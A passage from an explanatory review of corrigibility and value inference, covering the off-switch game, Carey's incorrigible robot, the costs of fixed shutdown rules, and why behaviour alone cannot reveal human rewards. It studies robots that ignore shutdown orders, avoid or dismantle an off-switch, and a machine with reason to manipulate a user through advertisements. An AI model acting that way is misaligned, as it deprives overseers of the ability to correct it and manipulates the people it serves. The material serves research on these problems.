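The same cancellation can preserve the robot's decision to wait in the off-switch game. A person with β = 0.5 and values of 2 and −4 behaves exactly like one with β = 0.1 and values of 10 and −20. A robot that wrongly assumed β = 0.1 but learned the possible values from the first person's choices would infer 10 and −20, and waiting would again be worth more than acting (5.4 versus 4). A wrong β causes harm when the values come from another source, such as a prior or a price list.

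Milli and colleagues recommend the simpler robot partly because it is at least as likely to obey a first order as any other inferring robot. However, it acts on a single estimate without accounting for its uncertainty, which matters when it can choose whether to ask. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that deferring to a fallible person is never the best choice for such a robot. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose between acting, doing nothing and deferring. The robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while three versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

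Disobedience becomes harmful when the robot doesn't know everything the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot believes that its owner cares only about speed, and she orders it to take the middle of three routes because the fastest one passes a school. The fastest route would be best if she liked speed and the slowest would be best if she disliked it, so the robot never has a reason to choose the middle one. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out some of those features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the one that always obeyed.

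In one proposed test for missing features, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether the reward inferred from each order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If the check often fails, the robot obeys permanently. The test helped when features were missing and did not reduce long-run performance when none were.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the test would miss. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it gives both the same label, and it always performs the bad one. When the person orders the good action, the robot records an order with that label, which matches its prediction. The robot therefore passes the test perfectly but keeps performing the bad action indefinitely.

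### Orders the robot cannot interpret

In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. If the robot chooses the risky action, she can still order it to shut down, for a reward of 0. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot wrongly believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

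The faulty robot considers the risky action best in both cases, so it believes a shutdown order would be wrong in either. It allows a chance below 1 per cent that the person gives a random order, and this is the only way it can explain a shutdown order. Since a random order is equally likely in both cases, the robot learns nothing from the order and carries on. The sign error coincides with the bad outcome 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever she orders.

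A robot can be impossible to correct even when its reward hypotheses include the true reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns adding blocks to a structure that could become either of two shapes. The next block has to go at the side for the shape the person wants, but it could go at the side or on top for the other shape.

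A robot that models a person as a literal Boltzmann builder learns little when she places a block at the side. Even if β is infinite, that move has a probability of 1 if she wants the first shape and 1/2 if she wants the second, so it only doubles the odds of the first. If she wants the first shape and the robot starts with a 30 per cent belief in it, the robot ends at 46 per cent and completes the second. It also completes the second if she puts the block on top instead. With any starting belief below a third, no move of hers can prevent this, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

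Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a builder can always get what she wants if the robot reads her moves pedagogically, expecting her to choose the one that best reveals her goal. The robot then takes a block at the side to mean the first shape and a block on top to mean the second. They argue that this reading makes the robot easier to control even if its model of her is inaccurate. But a literal builder who wanted the second shape would put the block at the side half the time, and the robot would then build the first.

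### What a wider prior costs

One response to Berk's theorem is to give the robot a prior that covers many human models, including the true one. A robot that is uncertain only about β may still defer. If it assigns equal probability to the person in the first example being perfect and to their having β = 0.1, the expected value of waiting is the average of 1.6 and 0.56, or 1.08, which is still higher than the value of acting.

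A very wide prior also includes people who get everything backwards. Such a person would allow only the bad plan, so waiting for her answer is worth −0.8. If the robot thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the person is like this, and expects perfect answers otherwise, it acts without asking. More data may not help, because a backwards person with the opposite reward behaves exactly like a sensible one. A robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to ask her, but it loses that reason if it doubts that her answers reflect what she wants.

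Extra uncertainty also makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who made a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified. The robot had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Carey adds that no machine can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers would have to use approximations, which would also have to be free of serious mistakes. Neth objects that choosing the right prior is presumably as hard as writing down the right reward, the problem uncertainty was supposed to avoid.

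Designers could remove one source of apparent error more easily, by using a model of human choice that allows for options people can't compare. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people who have to choose between such options may choose differently the next time. A robot that assumes people can compare all options will treat the reversal as a mistake, which makes their answers seem less worth waiting for.

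### What a fixed rule costs

The alternative is to make the robot obey a shutdown order regardless of what it has inferred. This works in Carey's game, where the person orders the safe action and then, if the robot takes the risky one anyway, orders it to shut down. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

The rule fails if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where she can stop it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down removes its reason to avoid that point, but then a working robot shuts down too and does nothing useful. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works only if avoiding that point lowers the robot's reward. If it can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch, for example by reusing the switch's parts, it does so. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown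 module that the robot has no incentive to remove, but doesn't show how to build one.

A robot bound by a rule it can't evade still loses whatever it could gain by overruling the person's mistakes. With the person whose β is 0.1, obeying is worth 0.56 and acting alone is worth 0.8. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical fixes for shutdown impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that designers can't tell whether this tax is justified until the arguments that shutdown resistance is dangerous have stronger assumptions and evidence.

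Recent proposals try to write the rule into the robot's goals so that it has no incentive to circumvent it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, obeying a shutdown order takes strict priority over the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The assumed β then doesn't affect whether the robot obeys, because the robot no longer evaluates whether the order was a mistake. But strict priority also applies to tiny differences in probability. If one plan's risk of ignoring a shutdown order is one in a billion lower than another's, the robot has to prefer the lower-risk plan, even if that plan gets almost none of the task done.

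## Can the model of human error be learned instead of assumed?

A designer who doesn't know how people err could have a machine learn the planner, which maps a person's reward function to their policy. The machine would fit the planner and the reward function to the same data. A neural network can represent very complicated functions, so a learned planner might include biases that psychologists have never described. But the data contain only the behaviour that the planner and the reward function produce together.

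### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward function. They assume that the observer knows everything about the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) is the person's policy. Every R has such a planner, because a planner can return the observed policy whatever reward it receives.

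Suppose a woman always walks to work through the park. Three odd explanations fit her walks perfectly, along with everything else she does:

- She has an indifferent planner and a reward of zero everywhere. She wants nothing and would take the same route whatever she wanted, so no route is better for her than another.
- She has a greedy planner, which considers only the next action, and a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. She never makes a mistake, so nobody can improve on her route.
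- She has an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, and the negative of that reward function. She always does the worst possible thing, so any other route would be better.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Observing her in more environments can resolve some of the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known, but it doesn't help here, because each of these planners can also produce whatever she does in another town.

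The machine also can't rule out large losses by acting cautiously. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the machine picks one of two routes for her, each worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible loss is 2, which occurs when it chooses a route worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always picks the park, it loses 2 when she hates the park and loves the high street. If it tosses a coin, it loses at most 1 on average, and no other rule has a smaller worst case.

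### Would the simplest explanation be right?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether it would remove the degenerate pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability.

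For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly longer than that program. The greedy pair, for example, needs only the policy and a line that returns 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other.

The argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true planner and reward, while the other pairs take millions of characters. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which a few operations, such as turning a policy into a reward or reversing signs, never add more than c bits. Ordinary programming languages need only a few lines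 for these, so c is small. The lack of an agreed definition of a reasonable language is a weak objection, because a designer would already have to know the right answer to build a language that favours it.

A more serious gap is that a pair can be among the simplest without being the simplest. Suppose the shortest way to describe the woman's behaviour is to describe what she wants and how she reasons. Each degenerate pair is then that description plus some extra code. If the extra code takes 10 bits, the prior makes the degenerate pair 1,024 times less likely than the true one, and Occam's razor works. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends on the true pair being much longer than the policy alone, which they only conjecture.

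They give several reasons for the conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and the values a person reports can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple rule without finding one. The conjecture is plausible, but the disagreements don't establish it. They show that picking out one particular account takes extra information, but the shortest acceptable account might still be short.

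The backwards planner, which produces the same behaviour from the opposite reward, is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" may not make a program any longer, so an observer can't rely on simplicity to tell whether the woman likes the park or hates it.

Other measures of complexity have the same problem. If only the reward has to be simple, an observer would choose the indifferent pair, because its reward is zero. If only the planner has to be simple, the observer would choose the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but the observer could still divide the situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

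### The value judgement in Boltzmann rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs a *normative assumption*, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They say observation alone cannot supply this belief, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

Boltzmann rationality combines claims about behaviour that can be tested with an assumption that no record of choices can test. One testable claim is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which a researcher can check by adding a third option, such as a blue bus to a choice between a car and a red bus. The untestable assumption is that the options people choose more often are better for them. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a designer who requires β to be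 positive is assuming that people are sensible rather than perverse, which almost everyone would accept.

Asking the woman what she wants doesn't solve the problem in principle. Her policy includes how she answers such questions, so an indifferent planner would produce the same answers. Treating her answer as sincere is another normative assumption, though often a reasonable one.

In the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano reached a similar position by a practical argument. In the "easy" problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open. A machine can match an expert by copying, and predicting the expert more accurately only improves the copy. To do better than the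 expert, it has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard. The model of error specifies those parts, and Christiano wrote that this model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

### Learned planners in simulation

The impossibility result leaves open how little a designer has to assume. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two fairly weak assumptions. The observer knows either the demonstrator's reward in some tasks or only that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Both versions also assume that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. The researchers call this a strong assumption because people may have different habits for different tasks.

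The demonstrators were programs that moved around random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. One planned perfectly. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated this. Each came with and without Boltzmann noise, for twelve in all.

The observer's planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. With known rewards, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations, froze it, and then adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other grids until its output matched the demonstrator's behaviour. Without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. For comparison, they trained some networks only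 on perfect choosers and others only on Boltzmann-rational choosers, and ran an exact planning calculation for a nearly perfect chooser.

The scores below show how much reward a machine earned by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

| Observer's planner | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
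| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network started near optimal, then fitted | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network fitted with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, nearly perfect choice | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat the better fixed assumption by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Much of this gain came from not having to decide in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. Without noise, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed perfect choice, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. The clearest sign of a learned bias came from the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the network trained with known rewards scored about 99 per cent and the Boltzmann assumption scored 75 to 77 per cent. With the noisy overconfident demonstrator, however,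 that network scored 79 per cent and the Boltzmann assumption scored 84 per cent.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy "dwarfed" the benefit of learning. They based this on the perfect demonstrator, for which the exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the network trained on known rewards scored 87. The conclusion is too general, because across all twelve demonstrators the exact calculation did worse than either learned planner, failing badly on the noisy ones. An exact planner is better only if its assumptions are roughly right.

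The network with no starting assumption illustrates the impossibility result. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted the perfect demonstrator's actions 72 per cent of the time, more often than any other method, yet its inferred rewards were almost worthless. Training had found a planner and rewards that worked together, but nothing made those rewards useful with a different planner. The exact calculation predicted only 26 per cent of the actions, partly because several moves are often equally good, but its rewards earned 98 per cent of the maximum. Milli and Dragan proved that better prediction can mean worse inference, and these results show that this can happen in ordinary training.

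### How economists separate wants from beliefs

Economists have faced a version of this problem since the 1990s. Rawat and Rust explain that a person's choices aren't enough to determine their rewards, their beliefs and how steeply they discount the future all at once, because there are far more unknowns than observations. In a task with ten situations and two actions, the person's policy supplies ten independent numbers, but the unknowns are one discount factor, 20 rewards and 180 probabilities that represent their beliefs.

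Even when the beliefs, the discount factor and the Boltzmann form are all known, one useless reward function always fits the person's choices perfectly. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Every future situation then has a soft value of zero, so the person appears to want each action purely for itself, as in a noisy version of the greedy pair.

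To exclude such answers, economists often use an *anchor action*, whose reward they treat as known in each situation. Suppose a reader has two episodes of a serial left and can quit before either. They read the first episode half the time and, when they do, go on to the second 73 per cent of the time. Assume that β = 1, that there is no discounting, and that quitting has a reward of 0. The second episode must then have a reward of 1, and having the choice of reading it is worth 1.31. Since the reader starts the first episode only half the time, its own reward must be −1.31, which means they find it dull but sometimes read it to reach the second.

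The inferred value matters if the publisher wants to sell the first episode alone. With the anchor, the model predicts that 21 per cent would read it, while the logarithm rule predicts 50 per cent. But the anchor can be wrong. If quitting is worth 1, because the reader then has the evening free, the model predicts only 9 per cent from the same choices. All three versions fit the original data perfectly. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues used quitting as an anchor in a 2026 study of serialised fiction.

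Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This rules out mistaken beliefs, such as those of a woman reading her map upside down, before researchers observe any behavior. When the reward is obvious, researchers can infer beliefs instead of assuming them. Anderson and colleagues assumed in 2025 that professional tennis players want to win the game, and inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Reddy and colleagues likewise inferred beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Researchers can also observe people in two environments. If actions have sufficiently different effects in each, and the person plans in the assumed way in both, the observations determine the rewards up to a constant.

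All of these methods assume a planner instead of learning one. They assume that people maximise their reward, apart from private reasons the observer can't see. That may be good enough for a forecast. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car buyers want in order to predict the effects of a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol. If Denmark made the change, the forecast could be checked against sales. They also concluded that most Danes would be better off, but sales figures can't test that claim because it assumes that people buy what is good for them.

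### Does accurate prediction settle what counts as a mistake?

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to make human behaviour fairly predictable, and psychologists have since trained large models to predict it. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. The model predicts people's decisions well across many kinds of task. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the model's creators consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because they take reproducing behaviour to indicate some similarity to the mechanisms behind it. The 2026 paper raises theoretical concerns about that inference.

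A perfect model of this kind would be the table of behaviour that Christiano's problem starts with. It could predict that someone will smoke tomorrow and say they want to quit, but it would not determine whether the smoking or the statement was the mistake.

Examining how a person reaches a decision might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and is judging by the odds, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and is judging by his manner. Each motive leads to the same call through a different calculation, so somebody who could read her thoughts like a computer program could tell which she had. They would still need assumptions about what the quantities in her head mean, such as which one stands for her chance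 of winning. Researchers can inspect the calculations of a behavioural model like Centaur, but these reveal Alice's reasons only if the model reaches its predictions in the same way she reaches her decisions.

The question becomes urgent when a machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. Suppose a phone shows the woman advertisements until she walks along the high street every day. Either she has come to like shops or the advertisements have overridden what she wants, and her walks fit both explanations. A machine that is unsure which is true may have a reason to manipulate her. If it sees a 5 per cent chance that her new wants are real, and satisfying them would be worth 30, the advertisements are worth 1.5 on average, even if they are worth nothing otherwise. They therefore look better than leaving her to enjoy a park worth 1.

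### Borrowing people's own assumptions

People interpret one another all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so a designer might hope to get those assumptions from a language model.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models available in 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems where people had chosen between two gambles. People's real choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule of always picking the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with the real choices. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers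 were less rational and closer to what people had done.

The researchers also tested the reverse task. Someone picks one bundle of sweets over others, and the observer judges how strongly the choice suggests a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, which correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes Boltzmann choice. With electric shocks in place of sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o's rankings and people's fell to 0.87.

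Copying how people interpret each other could therefore lead a designer back to something close to the Boltzmann model. The evidence is narrow, because choices between bundles of sweets leave little room for temptation or false beliefs. People recognise both in other settings, as they did with the walks past the doughnut shop. Newer language models may also predict people's choices differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences become more like people's, while their answers to questions about beliefs are often rational. But the study tested the models' own choices, which may differ from the choices they predict people will make.

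### Is there a single reward to find?

All these methods assume that a person has a reward function, even if it is hard to find. Christiano suspected that cognitive science might eventually show that the question "wasn't well defined". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, and that these preferences need not fit on a single scale.

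Their example is someone who must decide between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither better, without finding them equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and if neither number is higher, they are equal. Suppose an improvement to housing is normally enough to raise an option's share of choices from 50 to 73 per cent. If the person found the two countries equally good, adding the improvement to one of them should raise its share to 73 per cent. But someone who can't compare freedom with security may be just as undecided as before.

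An observer who found this pattern would know that one reward function with one β didn't fit, but couldn't be sure that the person's values were incomparable. A low β for this decision would also explain the pattern, as in Xing's model of people who give little attention to a difference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates the options separately by each of several standards, such as freedom and security, then combines the evaluations as far as possible, and finally decides. Choices alone may reveal too little about the standards, so the team suggests using language models to supply approximate meanings for words such as "helpful". Few researchers make such distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a substitute.

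A richer model of what people want makes the planner problem harder, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly acknowledge. For example, a person might buy ten apples and then two oranges. If their utility can depend in any way on the whole sequence, the observer can't rule out that it is 1 for exactly that sequence and 0 for every other, which is the greedy pair again. The three-stage model also has more hidden parts than a planner and a reward, so it needs at least as many assumptions.

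They favour assuming *resource rationality*, which treats apparent errors as the result of using limited time and thought sensibly. They suggest that this may avoid the impossibility result where simplicity fails. It counts against some of the degenerate pairs, since a woman who wanted nothing would have no reason to spend effort planning a route, and one who worked hard to get the worst outcome would be wasting her effort. But it makes the greedy pair more plausible, because that pair requires almost no thought. To exclude it, an observer would also have to assume that rewards are fairly simple, since the greedy pair's reward has to specify what she does in every situation.

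Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach and thought it extremely difficult in practice. Many biases look like a sensible use of thought only in the environment where people evolved, and explaining them that way assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not. Resource rationality is still a more informative assumption than simplicity, because researchers can test many of its predictions, such as that people make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think. But those tests can't show that the choices people make after long thought are the ones that reveal what they want.

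The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks than it seems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions where people are willing to trade one value against another, and Christiano thought a simple model of error was good enough for driving from one place to another. A driver who accepts ten more minutes to avoid a toll has already compared time and money on a single scale, but someone deciding whether to emigrate may never compare the values involved that way.
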